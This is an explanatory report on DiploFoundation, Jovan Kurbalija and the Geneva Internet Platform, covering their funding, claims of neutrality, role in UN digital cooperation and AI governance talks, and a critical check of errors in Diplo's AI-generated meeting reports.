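# Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform: Their Work on AI Governance

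## What is Diplo, who leads it and who pays for it?

DiploFoundation (Diplo) is a small non-profit organisation that trains diplomats, researches digital policy and publishes news about it. The governments of Malta and Switzerland set it up in 2002, and it has offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington, DC. Its founding director, Jovan Kurbalija, still leads it. He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a centre for briefings and discussion on digital policy that Diplo operates for the Swiss authorities. In *DiploFoundation & Geneva Internet Platform*, a page on the site of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Diplo describes its mission as helping small and developing nations to assert their influence in world diplomacy. Artificial intelligence is now one of its main subjects, and much of its AI work (courses for diplomats, briefings, reports from UN meetings) follows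 a pattern it developed years earlier for internet policy.

### From Malta to Geneva

In 1992 Kurbalija, a former diplomat, set up a small unit on information technology and diplomacy at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies in Malta. Two years later he began teaching courses on the internet's effect on diplomacy. According to the author's note in Kurbalija's *An Introduction to Internet Governance* (4th edition), the unit became DiploFoundation in 2002, after a decade of training, research and publishing.

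Internet governance, the subject of that book, means the rules, institutions and negotiations that shape how the internet runs and how people use it. No single body is in charge of it. In Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija, Director of the DiploFoundation* (2014), Kurbalija explained that, within a few kilometres of the GIP's office in Geneva, states discussed e-commerce at the World Trade Organization, online privacy at the UN Human Rights Council, telecommunications at the International Telecommunication Union and intellectual property at the World Intellectual Property Organization. The agenda also changes from month to month. Digital Watch's *Internet governance in July and August 2014* (2014) describes one of the GIP's monthly online briefings for diplomats, which covered net neutrality (whether network operators must treat all traffic alike) and a European court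 case against Google over the "right to be forgotten".

Many of these processes are multistakeholder, meaning that companies, technical bodies, academics and civil society take part alongside governments, whereas only states negotiate in a multilateral process. The best-known multistakeholder example is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting that grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society and takes no binding decisions. One of the longest-running disputes in the field has been over how large a role participants other than governments should have.

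A large foreign ministry can send a specialist to each of these venues, but a small state may have a handful of diplomats in Geneva, each following several unrelated negotiations at once. Some states have no mission there. Diplo's training addresses that shortage. One format is the "just-in-time" course, which teaches diplomats about a negotiation while they are preparing for it. The GIP's first such course ran from 6 March to 8 May 2014 and taught twenty diplomats about internet policy, mainly to prepare them for NETmundial, a multistakeholder meeting on the future of internet governance that Brazil hosted that April.

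Participants in the longer online courses learn by discussing a text. According to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), a group of up to 30 people reads a lecture each week and writes comments and questions directly on it. The lecturer and the other participants reply there, and the group meets online at the end of the week to discuss anything unresolved. Some programmes add a simulation, such as one in Accra in June 2024 in which 22 participants from ten West African countries and their regional commission role-played a UN negotiation on cybersecurity.

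Diplo's *From classrooms to workflows* reports that 640 people took 26 online courses in 2025. About 64% of them came from developing and least developed countries, and 92% of participants completed their course. These figures support Diplo's claim to reach the countries it was set up for. It is much harder to establish whether trained diplomats then get more out of negotiations, and completion rates are not evidence that they do.

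The Swiss authorities and Diplo launched the GIP on 8 April 2014, after almost three years of discussion. *Geneva Internet Platform Launches* (Astruc, 2014) describes a plan for the platform to be open to everyone with a stake in internet governance, and to host debate, monitor policy and train officials. At the launch, Diplo also showed a text-analysis tool that it had run on all 188 submissions to NETmundial to predict where participants would agree and disagree.

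Digital Watch, the GIP's online observatory, launched on 28 September 2015. Diplo's partner in it was the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. In the launch announcement, the Internet Society (2015) and the GIP called internet governance "daunting" for newcomers because it is decentralised and runs on parallel tracks. They offered the site as a single place to find an overview.

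### Kurbalija's career

Kurbalija trained in international law, diplomacy and information technology. ICANNWiki's *Jovan Kurbalija*, an entry in a wiki about the internet's naming system, identifies him as a former Yugoslav diplomat, but the biographies on Diplo's own sites don't name the country. He served on the UN Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004–05, advised the chairman of the IGF from 2006 to 2010, and sat on NETmundial's High Level Multistakeholder Committee in 2013–14. These dates come from Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, a profile on Diplo's own observatory. The College of Europe, where he has taught, gives the same dates, which is some confirmation, though institutions usually print the biography a speaker sends them.

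His book *An Introduction to Internet Governance* has probably reached more people than any of these posts. Modern Diplomacy's author note *Jovan Kurbalija* reports 11 translations and describes the book as a textbook at many universities.

In 2018–19 Kurbalija was co-executive director of the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. He was on leave from both Diplo and the GIP, according to *Jovan Kurbalija*, a speaker page from that time by the think tank ITIF. Stephanie Borg Psaila, a Maltese lawyer and former journalist, replaced him as Diplo's interim director and as head of the GIP, according to Digital Watch's *Stephanie Borg Psaila*. He later returned to both posts. Kurbalija has therefore worked inside several of the processes that Diplo teaches and reports on. This gives Diplo knowledge that an outsider would lack, but it also means that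 Diplo is not a fully detached observer of UN digital policy.

### Board, staff and money

A seven-member Board of Administrators governs Diplo. Its chairman is Bernardino Regazzoni, a former Swiss ambassador. The other members are Victor Camilleri, a former Maltese ambassador to the UN; André Xuereb, Malta's ambassador for digital affairs; Maud Vuyelwa Dlomo, South Africa's ambassador to Madagascar; Isabelle Ragonesi of the University of Malta; Markus Kummer, a former board member of ICANN, the corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names; and Kurbalija, who is Diplo's executive director and the board's secretary. It is fairly common for the director of a small foundation to sit on its board.

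Below the board, Borg Psaila is now director of digital policy. Sorina Teleanu is director of knowledge and the GIP's contact person, Jovan Njegić heads the AI and data team, and Andrijana Gavrilović edits Digital Watch and runs diplomatic reporting. For 2024, DiploFoundation counted 51 staff and associates, 36 lecturers and research fellows, and 21 senior fellows. Because the 51 includes associates, the number of full-time employees may well be smaller.

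Diplo's income in 2024 was €3,146,703, up about 10% from €2,864,734 in 2023. It spent €2,708,902 on direct costs and €298,218 on administration. After finance costs, it had a surplus of €96,409, compared with €68,691 the year before. The 2024 surplus was only about 3% of income, so Diplo depends on its funders renewing their support.

Who those funders are is public, but for the most part what they give is not. The financial statement in the annual report is a single table with one line for income. Elsewhere in the report Diplo names the sources and the work they support:

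- The Swiss authorities support the GIP. Digital Watch specifies the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the canton of Geneva.
- The Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation backs work on digitalisation in poorer countries. Diplo says that this support also strengthens its "institutional resilience", which suggests that some of it is not tied to a single project.
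- The FDFA established the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace, a project about what companies and other non-state bodies owe to agreed cyber norms. The canton, a centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL, the telecoms company Swisscom and the bank UBS support it too.
- The European Union co-funds a four-year project, begun in January 2024, to bring civil society groups into internet governance. The Ford Foundation pays for related work.
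- GIZ, the German development agency, supported training on cyber diplomacy and a project on disinformation.
- The US mission to the UN in Geneva supported briefings on new technologies for diplomats from small and developing countries, until that project ended in June 2024.
- Malta pays for scholarships, course development and the upkeep of the learning platform.

Diplo also charges fees for its master's programme, which it runs with the University of Malta.

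Unlike Diplo's other funders, Malta publishes an amount, in a budget line for Diplo. The Maltese Ministry for Finance's *Ministry for Foreign Affairs and Tourism* (2024) records €125,000 spent in 2023, or 4.4% of Diplo's income that year, with the same sum approved for 2024 and 2025. The ministry's *Financial Estimates 2026* (2026) repeats the figure. Other Maltese money could reach Diplo under other headings, so the percentage is best read as a minimum. Even so, Malta, one of Diplo's two founding states, covers only a small part of the budget. The number of Swiss-backed programmes suggests that Switzerland gives a good deal more, but no published figure shows how much.

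### What the GIP and Digital Watch produce

Much of the GIP's work happens in meetings, and in 2024 it held more than 60 briefings and consultations. Some were for its Tech Attachés Circle, an informal group of Geneva-based diplomats who follow digital issues. The group gives special attention to diplomats from small and developing states. Its 2024 programme included the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI in February and the first draft of the Global Digital Compact (the agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN members adopted that September) in April. The GIP also maintains a directory of Geneva institutions that deal with digital policy and gives annual awards to local organisations for communicating well online.

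The Digital Watch observatory covers more than 40 policy issues. Readers can look up an issue, an organisation or a negotiation and find an overview, recent news and a calendar of events. In 2024 it published over 3,000 updates, 48 weekly newsletters, and ten monthly newsletters in both English and French. Its reports from large conferences now rely heavily on AI.

The audience has grown quickly. DiploFoundation gives these numbers of active users for its two main websites:

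| Website | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dig.watch (Digital Watch) | 262,238 | 451,213 | 798,000 | 77% |
| diplomacy.edu (Diplo) | 364,128 | 403,218 | 633,475 | 57% |

The growth rates here are calculated from the user numbers. The annual report's caption for the Digital Watch figures gives growth as 57%, but the same caption appears under the diplomacy.edu figures, where it is correct, so it was probably copied by mistake. The error is harmless and understates Diplo's success. The same report's section on Malta's scholarships also gives the number of small-state participants for 2023, though it should cover 2024. Diplo's figures about itself are worth checking against the underlying numbers where these are available.

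User counts also don't show who the users are. A diplomat preparing for a vote and a student who arrived from a search engine each count once. Diplo links the growth to a 2023 redesign that made the site more visible in search results.

### Is the GIP neutral ground?

Diplo and its Swiss backers have called the GIP neutral from the start. At the launch, Alexandre Fasel, then Switzerland's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, promised an impartial space in which all sides could feel confident. The practical case for such a space is that small delegations need information on negotiations from somebody who is not lobbying them, and that specialists in security, human rights and technology seldom meet unless a third party invites them. The GIP's *About GIP* page also asserts that most global actors recognise the platform as a place for different views, but it offers no survey or other evidence.

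The same page lists the FDFA, OFCOM and the canton of Geneva, all Swiss public bodies, as the members of the GIP's steering committee. OFCOM's director of international affairs, Thomas Schneider, also appears among Diplo's lecturers. In its annual report, Diplo calls the GIP "trusted and neutral" and, in the next paragraph, credits it with "contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere".

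Whether those two descriptions clash depends on the goals. One of Switzerland's goals is clearly for digital diplomacy to happen in Geneva. Astruc reported in 2014 that the GIP's founders meant it to affirm the city as the world centre of internet governance. The wider policy of promoting Geneva has become more urgent since then, as other states compete to host international organisations. In June 2025, the government allocated CHF 269 million to "International Geneva", the cluster of UN agencies and other bodies in the city, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council is investing a quarter of a billion Swiss francs* (2025).

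The GIP openly favours Geneva as the place for talks. Its home page, *WHERE TECHNOLOGY MEETS HUMANITY*, promotes the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027, and one of its 2024 sessions for attachés dealt with the "relevance for Geneva" of the Global Digital Compact. This preference matters more when states are deciding whether to base a new AI body in Geneva, New York or elsewhere than when they are arguing over what the rules should be. Switzerland can want talks held in Geneva and still let every participant speak, and it has a strong reason to do so, since a platform that visibly favoured Swiss positions would soon lose its participants.

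There is little outside assessment of the GIP. Michael Møller, who then headed the UN's Geneva office, welcomed it as "crucial", but his office shares the Swiss interest in the city. The Internet Society, which helped to present Digital Watch as neutral, was a partner in launching it. Astruc's article reports the claim of neutrality without testing it. The only sceptic on record is R Tayob, a reader who commented on that article. Tayob praised Diplo's work but argued that rich countries had already beaten poor ones in the fight for control of the internet's core resources, and that a platform in that position should take sides, above all for privacy. A reader's comment is weak evidence of how the GIP behaves, but the argument is serious. Treating all participants alike does nothing by itself about their unequal power, and training for small states only partly addresses it.

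A researcher could fairly easily collect better evidence by comparing how Digital Watch covers Swiss proposals and rival ones, or by asking missions that disagree with Switzerland whether they use and trust the briefings. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Diplo could answer part of the question itself by stating in its next annual report how much of its income comes from Bern and Geneva.

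## What did Kurbalija do at the UN, and how does Diplo follow its work on AI?

In July 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to advise on how governments, companies, researchers and civil society could work together better on digital technology. Kurbalija was one of two people running the panel's secretariat. The panel's report fed into later UN agreements that cover AI, and Diplo now follows each draft of those agreements.

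### The panel and its secretariat

The panel had 20 independent members. Melinda Gates of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese technology company Alibaba chaired it. According to the UN's *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* page, the other 18 included the economist Jean Tirole, the former Swiss president Doris Leuthard and Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols. All served in a personal capacity. They met in person in September 2018, January 2019 and April 2019, held several virtual meetings, and submitted their report on 10 June 2019.

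Kurbalija, whom the UN listed under Serbia, and Amandeep Singh Gill, from India, led the small secretariat that supported the panel's members. The panel consulted widely, and its plans, set out in a UN fact sheet from the time, included visits to capitals and technology hubs, discussions with experts, an online survey and a call for written contributions. When he spoke about the panel's work at a Western Balkan summit in April 2019, Kurbalija said that the region was absent from international discussions of digital policy and should adapt digital ideas to local conditions instead of copying others, according to Perucica (2019), in *Keynote*.

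Secretariats often draft much of what such panels publish, so Kurbalija may well have influenced the report's wording. But the conclusions are those of the members, who deliberated and submitted the report.

### What the panel recommended

The report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, has five sets of recommendations, covering an inclusive digital economy, skills and institutions, human rights, security, and global cooperation. For example, the members wanted all adults to have access to digital networks, health services and finance by 2030. They also proposed regional and global help desks for digital policy, and asked Guterres to review how human rights apply in the digital age.

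Recommendation 3C concerns AI. The members wanted developers to design autonomous systems so that people could explain the systems' decisions and humans would be accountable for their use. If a system refused someone a loan, for instance, the bank could not simply blame the software. The members suggested audits and certification to check whether systems met agreed standards, and opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

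The last part of the report is about how to organise digital cooperation. The panel found that existing arrangements lacked good metrics and that small and developing countries took too little part in them. It outlined three models:

- **IGF Plus** would strengthen the existing Internet Governance Forum. It would gain an advisory group, a help desk and a "cooperation accelerator" to bring together institutions working on the same problem. Its secretariat could have a link to the Secretary-General's office.
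- **Distributed co-governance** would rely on networks of interested groups to draft norms. The networks could advise governments and other institutions but would have no authority over them.
- **A digital commons architecture** would bring governments, businesses and civil society together to use technology for the UN's development goals and to limit social harm. Lead organisations would each take charge of a subject.

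The panel presented these as options and left the choice to later consultations.

### How others received the report

On 19 June 2019 Kurbalija presented the report at EuroDIG, a yearly European forum on internet governance. He stressed how widely the panel had consulted, including with gamers and science fiction writers, and said that multilateral and multistakeholder approaches complement each other. This account comes from *Digital cooperation* (2019) by Digital Watch, Diplo's own observatory, which was covering Diplo's director while he was on leave.

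The audience asked whether the IGF could become a decision-making body. Kurbalija replied that policymaking had to become more agile, but that it remained to be seen whether IGF Plus or another forum would provide this. When asked who would pay, he said the panel had discussed funding without making specific recommendations, and that he saw a willingness to support the proposals. He considered the help desks the easiest proposal to carry out. They would have done work similar to the GIP's briefings for small missions, so his interest in them is unsurprising, though this doesn't show that the idea was his.

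The harshest criticism came from the Internet Governance Project, a group of researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They thought the report's central declaration was so vague that nobody could disagree with it. They doubted all three models. IGF groups were already supposed to do what the cooperation accelerator would do, and internet engineers had little reason to join a digital commons when they already had open standards bodies. They also pointed out that the panel had complained of too many commissions and then proposed more. They predicted that the report would probably have no impact on internet governance.

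The Internet Society, Diplo's partner in launching Digital Watch, was more polite but shared some of these doubts. It had supported the panel but objected to the lack of transparency about how the UN chose its members. On IGF Plus, it questioned whether one forum could have both multistakeholder and multilateral legitimacy. If states begin to negotiate outcomes there, the other participants lose their equal footing. Kurbalija's remark that the two approaches are complementary doesn't really answer this, because the difficulty is who decides when they conflict. Global Partners Digital made a smaller complaint in *The UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel report on Digital Cooperation* (2019), that the panel had left terms such as "digital inclusion" loosely defined.

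### From the report to the Global Digital Compact

More than 100 states and organisations responded to the report with comments or offers to take part in the follow-up. Eight online roundtables, one of them on AI, then discussed the recommendations. On 11 June 2020 Guterres presented a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which included support for AI that is trustworthy, safe and based on human rights. The Roadmap opens with an account of the panel's work.

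In 2021 Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact (GDC) in another report, *Our Common Agenda*. He published a policy brief on it in May 2023. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who led the negotiations as co-facilitators, issued the first full text, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024. UN member states adopted the GDC on 22 September 2024.

States struggled to agree until the end. The co-facilitators put the third and fourth revisions to them under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Objections stopped both revisions, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024*, a bulletin from DENIC, which manages Germany's .de internet addresses.

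Few of the panel's institutional ideas made it into the GDC. The zero draft contains neither the help desks nor any of the three models by name, although states did reaffirm the IGF. Guterres's 2023 brief proposed a newer idea, an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to coordinate existing bodies. DFRLab's *a brave new reality after the UN’s Global Digital Compact* (2024) recounts that the forum won too little support from states or the internet community. The UN still wanted to centralise some digital governance, however. The zero draft proposed a dedicated technology office in the UN Secretariat, and such an office now oversees the GDC.

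The panel's principle of human accountability closely resembles a goal in the GDC, where states undertake to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. Negotiators added this goal only in the second revision, in June 2024, so they may have taken it from elsewhere. The GDC has no real equivalent of the panel's position on life-and-death decisions, since the new AI bodies deal only with non-military uses.

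The 2019 report did not recommend the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. States agreed to create both in the GDC, and the UN General Assembly settled how they would work on 26 August 2025, a date that the UN's *Pacto Digital Global* page confirms. The Internet Governance Project was therefore right to doubt the 2019 panel's models, but too dismissive of the report as a whole, which helped to start the process that led to the GDC.

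Gill, Kurbalija's former colleague, later became the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and in April 2026 he explained the Global Dialogue to journalists in Geneva. Kurbalija returned to Diplo, which now reports on the UN process that Gill helps to run.

### How Diplo tracked the negotiations

States negotiated the GDC in New York, but many of the diplomats Diplo serves work in Geneva. For them and anyone else who had not followed the talks from the start, Diplo maintained a page on the negotiations, Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. It has a timeline, summaries of the official documents and a link to a detailed reading by Diplo's Sorina Teleanu of the zero draft.

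The page is useful but not always reliable. Its main text correctly lists Sweden and Zambia as leading the final negotiations, but a timeline entry lists Rwanda and Zambia. A diplomat might miss that error, though they would easily notice the odd phrases elsewhere. Another entry gives a deadline for comments on the "zero draft of the redacted", and several descriptions of meetings begin with "The message explores" or "The message discusses". These passages read like unchecked output from summarising software.

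Diplo's comparisons of successive drafts are better. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, for example, follows a proposed UN advisory service on digital human rights through three versions. In the zero draft, states would have asked Guterres for a proposal to establish the service. In the first revision they only supported his call for it, and in the second they took note of the UN human rights office's existing efforts, with no new money. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, judged that the compact's wording on human rights became vaguer between the zero draft and adoption. Diplo's comparison shows one way this happened. It also records a change in the other direction, a new commitment not to restrict the flow of information in breach of international law.

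These comparisons show which words changed, but not which states wanted the change or what they got in return. A delegate deciding whom to approach for support needs this political information.

Alongside its written work, Diplo briefed the diplomats in its Tech Attachés Circle. It held a session on the zero draft of the GDC on 9 April 2024, eight days after the text came out. Sessions covering the GDC followed on 23 May and 4 July, eight days after the first and second revisions respectively. Another took place on 7 September, between the failure of the fourth revision and the final agreement, and on 10 October the group discussed next steps. Teleanu wrote a book on the GDC, which came out 47 days after the compact's adoption, according to Diplo's *Just-in-time publication*.

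Diplo once went beyond reporting. In March 2024, before the official zero draft of the Global Digital Compact, it published three experimental drafts of its own, two of them produced by its in-house AI tool, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024).

There is only slight evidence that delegations relied on any of this. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, has slides by Diplo (2024) about the first revision on its website, with links to Digital Watch, so the material did reach an organisation with many small island members. DiploFoundation lists the dates and subjects of its 2024 briefings but gives no attendance figures. It also reports that African diplomats asked for more targeted support after a training course in April 2024, but that request concerned cybersecurity negotiations. None of this shows that a delegation changed its position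 or proposed an amendment because of something Diplo published.

### One AI provision, from first draft to resolution

To show why this sort of tracking is useful, the table traces one provision, the plan for a UN scientific panel on AI, from the zero draft to the resolution that set up the panel.

| Text | Date | What it provided for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GDC zero draft | 1 April 2024 | Assessments of AI's risks and opportunities; reports every six months; early warnings if necessary; help with common definitions and assessment methods |
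| GDC first revision | 15 May 2024 | Other emerging technologies added to its subject |
| GDC second revision | 26 June 2024 | AI only; no more mention of definitions or assessment methods |
| Adopted GDC | 22 September 2024 | "Independent" added to its name; balanced geographic representation; no reporting interval |
| Draft resolution, third revision | 24 June 2025 | Up to two reports a year to the General Assembly; no UN employees; at most two members of any nationality |
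| Adopted resolution | 26 August 2025 | 40 members; non-military AI only |

Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* gives the zero draft's wording, and Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* gives the first change. The adopted wording, in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, confirms Diplo's account of the second revision. It limits the panel to AI and no longer includes the work on definitions and methods.

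That deletion matters because rules on AI depend on what counts as an AI system and how its risks are measured. A scientific body with a mandate to help settle those questions could influence regulation in many countries. In the same revision, the co-facilitators replaced "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding" elsewhere in the AI section. The new phrase, which is also in the panel's final mandate, is softer because a government can more easily ignore a contribution to understanding than a statement of consensus.

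States restored some of what the panel had lost when they negotiated its terms of reference in 2025. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes the return of more frequent reporting and a firm requirement for members to disclose conflicts of interest. The same revision explicitly excluded military AI from the resolution, and the fourth revision kept this limit (UN, 2025). CADE, the civil society project that Diplo coordinates, gives the figure of 40 members in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

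The first revision replaced the annual dialogue on AI governance with an "International Contact Group", and the second restored the dialogue with a lighter role. The contact group appears in neither the zero draft nor the adopted text. A neighbouring provision, which proposed a global fund for AI, lost its target of $100 million in June 2024.

Under the third revision of the 2025 resolution, states would have prepared a separate follow-up resolution on AI governance. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* points out that the fourth revision replaced this plan with negotiations under the diplomats in charge of the GDC's 2027 review.

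### The first Global Dialogue

According to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, states formally launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025. They held its first meeting in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Diplo covered the preparations in Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, which reports on an April press briefing by the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. López promised "tangible outcomes", and Tammsaar said the Dialogue would connect existing initiatives without duplicating them.

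A month later, Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva* listed the programme's four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, unequal access, safety, and human rights. Diplo's event page on Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, added practical details, such as a rule against attending in a purely personal capacity.

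These news items are helpful to a delegation that has to register and prepare. But they mostly relay what the organisers said about their own event and don't indicate whether to expect much from it. Kurbalija had forecast that AI governance would not advance in 2026, but the news items include none of that scepticism. Two outside assessments from August 2026 are more critical, though they had the advantage of being written after the meeting.

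*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, concludes that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China. It sees more promise in cooperation among other countries on technical matters: shared terminology, comparable risk categories and reports of AI incidents that regulators elsewhere can use. Costa Rica suggested at the meeting that countries could reach a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. A developer in a poorer country might then be able to show once that a system is safe, without paying for a new certificate in every market.

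Chatham House presents the "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan to link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator, as a result of the July meeting. Diplo's routine tracking is useful here, even without offering an opinion, because it shows that Gill had already described the Dialogue to journalists in those words in April. The meeting's main reported outcome was therefore at least partly the organisers' original plan for it.

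In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) are more positive about the process but more critical of its likely results. They work at the research group Digital Futures Lab and wrote the paper for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics. They report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The organisers also asked participants what the Dialogue could add to existing forums.

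Aneja and Gupta object that better consultation doesn't by itself make anybody act. Many of the harms discussed were already well documented, and participants seldom named the companies and governments responsible. The UN has no legal power to turn the talks into obligations, and the United States stayed away or took little part. Aneja and Gupta want mandatory disclosures by AI companies and enforceable limits. They also criticise the near-absence of military AI from the meeting, but this was due more to the mandate than to the meeting itself, because states had excluded the subject in the 2025 resolution.

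Aneja and Gupta agree with Chatham House that the Dialogue cannot compel anyone, but they disagree about whether modest technical cooperation is worth much without that power. Chatham House's programme is more achievable, because some of the states that would have to accept enforceable limits would not fully join the discussion. Aneja and Gupta are right, though, that common terminology will not stop a powerful company or government from causing harm.

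The UN plans to hold the Dialogue's second meeting in New York in May 2027. A new Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that they could give it less priority.

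## How does Diplo use AI in its own work, and how reliable is the result?

Since 2023 Diplo has used AI to transcribe and summarise the meetings it covers. It calls the method hybrid reporting, because software writes most of the text and people add their expertise. This lets Diplo publish reports quickly, and far more of them than its staff could write by hand. But the reports contain errors that would matter in a negotiation, and Diplo doesn't appear to have measured how common the errors are. Diplo also teaches diplomats to build simple AI tools.

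### The team and its tools

The AI and data team is small. Jovan Njegić heads it, and DiploFoundation names one other member for 2024, Anja Đajić, along with two developers of web and AI applications, Nikola Darinković and Miloš Vujić.

Diplo's main system is DiploAI, which seems to be the later name for DiploGPT. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes it as fine-tuned for diplomatic texts, meaning that developers gave an existing model extra training on such material. Staff use it to make AI assistants for courses, research and events. The assistant for India's AI summit in February 2026 offers several roles, including diplomat, historian and contrarian. In late 2024 Diplo was also working on a tool for square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not yet agreed. A delegate could ask how a draft would read if everyone accepted the European Union's brackets.

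Diplo's teaching supplies some of the material for these tools. Students and lecturers comment on course texts, and staff annotate other documents. These notes give the software context that the text alone lacks, such as what a silence procedure implies. Kurbalija has put the total at half a million annotations, but Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI*, an account of a Diplo event in 2025, says Diplo annotated half a million UN documents. Kurbalija's figure is much more plausible for an organisation of Diplo's size.

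### From recording to report

Andrijana Gavrilović, who runs Diplo's diplomatic reporting, used to write session reports by hand. After a 90-minute session she needed about two more hours to write it up, and by the third report of the day, she said, the sentences stopped making sense. She and Kurbalija explained the new method at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, in a session for which the IGF (2024) published the captions. It has seven steps:

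1. Diplo records the session.
2. Speech-recognition software produces a transcript, usually within 20 to 30 minutes. It can run to 30 pages.
3. Staff mark who is speaking and where each contribution begins and ends.
4. A language model condenses the transcript into a report of perhaps 1,000 words.
5. The software lists each speaker's arguments, the points on which speakers agreed or disagreed, their most striking remarks and possible follow-up questions.
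6. It draws a knowledge graph, a map that links speakers to the topics they discussed. Diplo combines the graphs for a whole day or event, so that readers can find people who raised the same subject in different rooms.
7. At large events, the software drafts a daily summary and staff add the points they found most interesting. Kurbalija said that Diplo always labels which parts are human.

Readers can also put questions to an AI assistant, which cites the sessions it draws on.

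People therefore mainly mark the speakers and edit the daily summary. Neither Gavrilović nor Kurbalija described anyone checking each session report against the recording before publication. Digital Watch's *IGF 2025 Highlights by DiploAI and experts* (2025) advertises "expert-verified" updates, but these were personalised messages for participants who had chosen topics in advance.

Diplo discloses only part of the technology it uses. Kurbalija told the IGF audience that Diplo used about 12 large language models, including internal ones, OpenAI's, Google's Gemini and Chinese models. Later in the same session he said everything Diplo had was based on open source, which is hard to reconcile with using OpenAI's models and Gemini. A Plus for Peace, a Swiss government site, describes DiploGPT as a mixture of proprietary and open-source parts, which is probably accurate. In January 2026 Kurbalija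 said Diplo ran small models on its own servers. The notice under a typical report names only DiploAI, so readers can't tell which model wrote the text or where it ran.

### How much Diplo produces

Gavrilović said that AI could generate 50 reports a day. DiploFoundation says it produced more than 120 session reports from eWeek, a conference on the digital economy run by the UN trade body UNCTAD. Diplo lists eWeek among its 2024 events. That year it also covered the IGF, the WTO Public Forum and UN General Assembly sessions on digital cooperation and AI.

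In 2025, Diplo reported on the IGF in Norway, with the forum's secretariat and the host government, and on the UN General Assembly's general debate. Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting with a human-AI edge* lists four session reports for the General Assembly's meeting on the information society in December 2025 and 50 for the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. For the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists 11 sessions under the heading "Session reports". Diplo doesn't appear to publish yearly totals.

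The most ambitious test was a pilot with Switzerland on ten meetings of the UN Security Council. Official records of Council meetings can take several weeks to appear and are long PDFs that are slow to search. DiploGPT had already covered several hundred meetings, but mostly on cyber and technology issues, so Switzerland and Diplo trained it on the official transcripts of about 20 Council meetings.

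The system may be most useful for searching speeches. Kurbalija said that diplomats at the General Assembly had asked it which countries' leaders supported both climate action and inclusiveness, then approached those delegations about a joint initiative. He knew of two such cases but did not identify them. Errors do little harm here because the diplomats soon meet the other delegation and can ask about its position.

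### One webinar, compared with its transcript

On 8 January 2026 Su Sonia Herring, a communications editor at Diplo, interviewed Kurbalija in a webinar about the year ahead. Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026) contains a report of the webinar, a full transcript and an analysis of the arguments. According to a notice at the end, DiploAI generated all three from the recording, and Diplo presents them "as-is", potential errors included. Because the transcript is also machine-generated, some possible errors can be checked only against the recording, but many mistakes are obvious without it.

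The report misquotes Kurbalija in places. It quotes him as arguing that new human rights, including one to remain "humanly imperfect", "are being ignored". He made that argument over several minutes and in other words. The quoted sentence is a heading that the software wrote for its analysis. Other quotations are close to the transcript but tidier. In his warning about "techno-slavery", the software smoothed the grammar and left out what came next: "I won't be alarmist, but we should be careful about it."

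The software also confused the two speakers. The transcript attributes to Kurbalija both Herring's remark about profit displacing human rights and her next question, which asks what he foresees. The analysis on the same page correctly attributes the remark to Herring. The report attributes two of Kurbalija's points to Herring: that a security risk was "completely under the radar", and that students who have AI write their essays stop developing critical thinking.

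There are also errors in names and numbers. The transcript has "Anthropic Cloud" for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and "ChargPT" for ChatGPT. The report corrects ChatGPT but keeps "Anthropic Cloud" inside a quotation. In the transcript, Kurbalija says the chipmaker Nvidia is worth more than the combined GDP of Africa, "something like 4.6 billion". The figure must be in trillions, so either he misspoke or the software misheard him. The analysis still repeats the number as evidence.

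The report omits his remarks on AI agents and on an investment bubble. The analysis includes his remarks on the bubble but not his forecast about agents. These gaps are serious because the event was about forecasting, and readers may later want to check what he predicted. The report also concludes that the next two years will be critical for AI, which neither speaker said.

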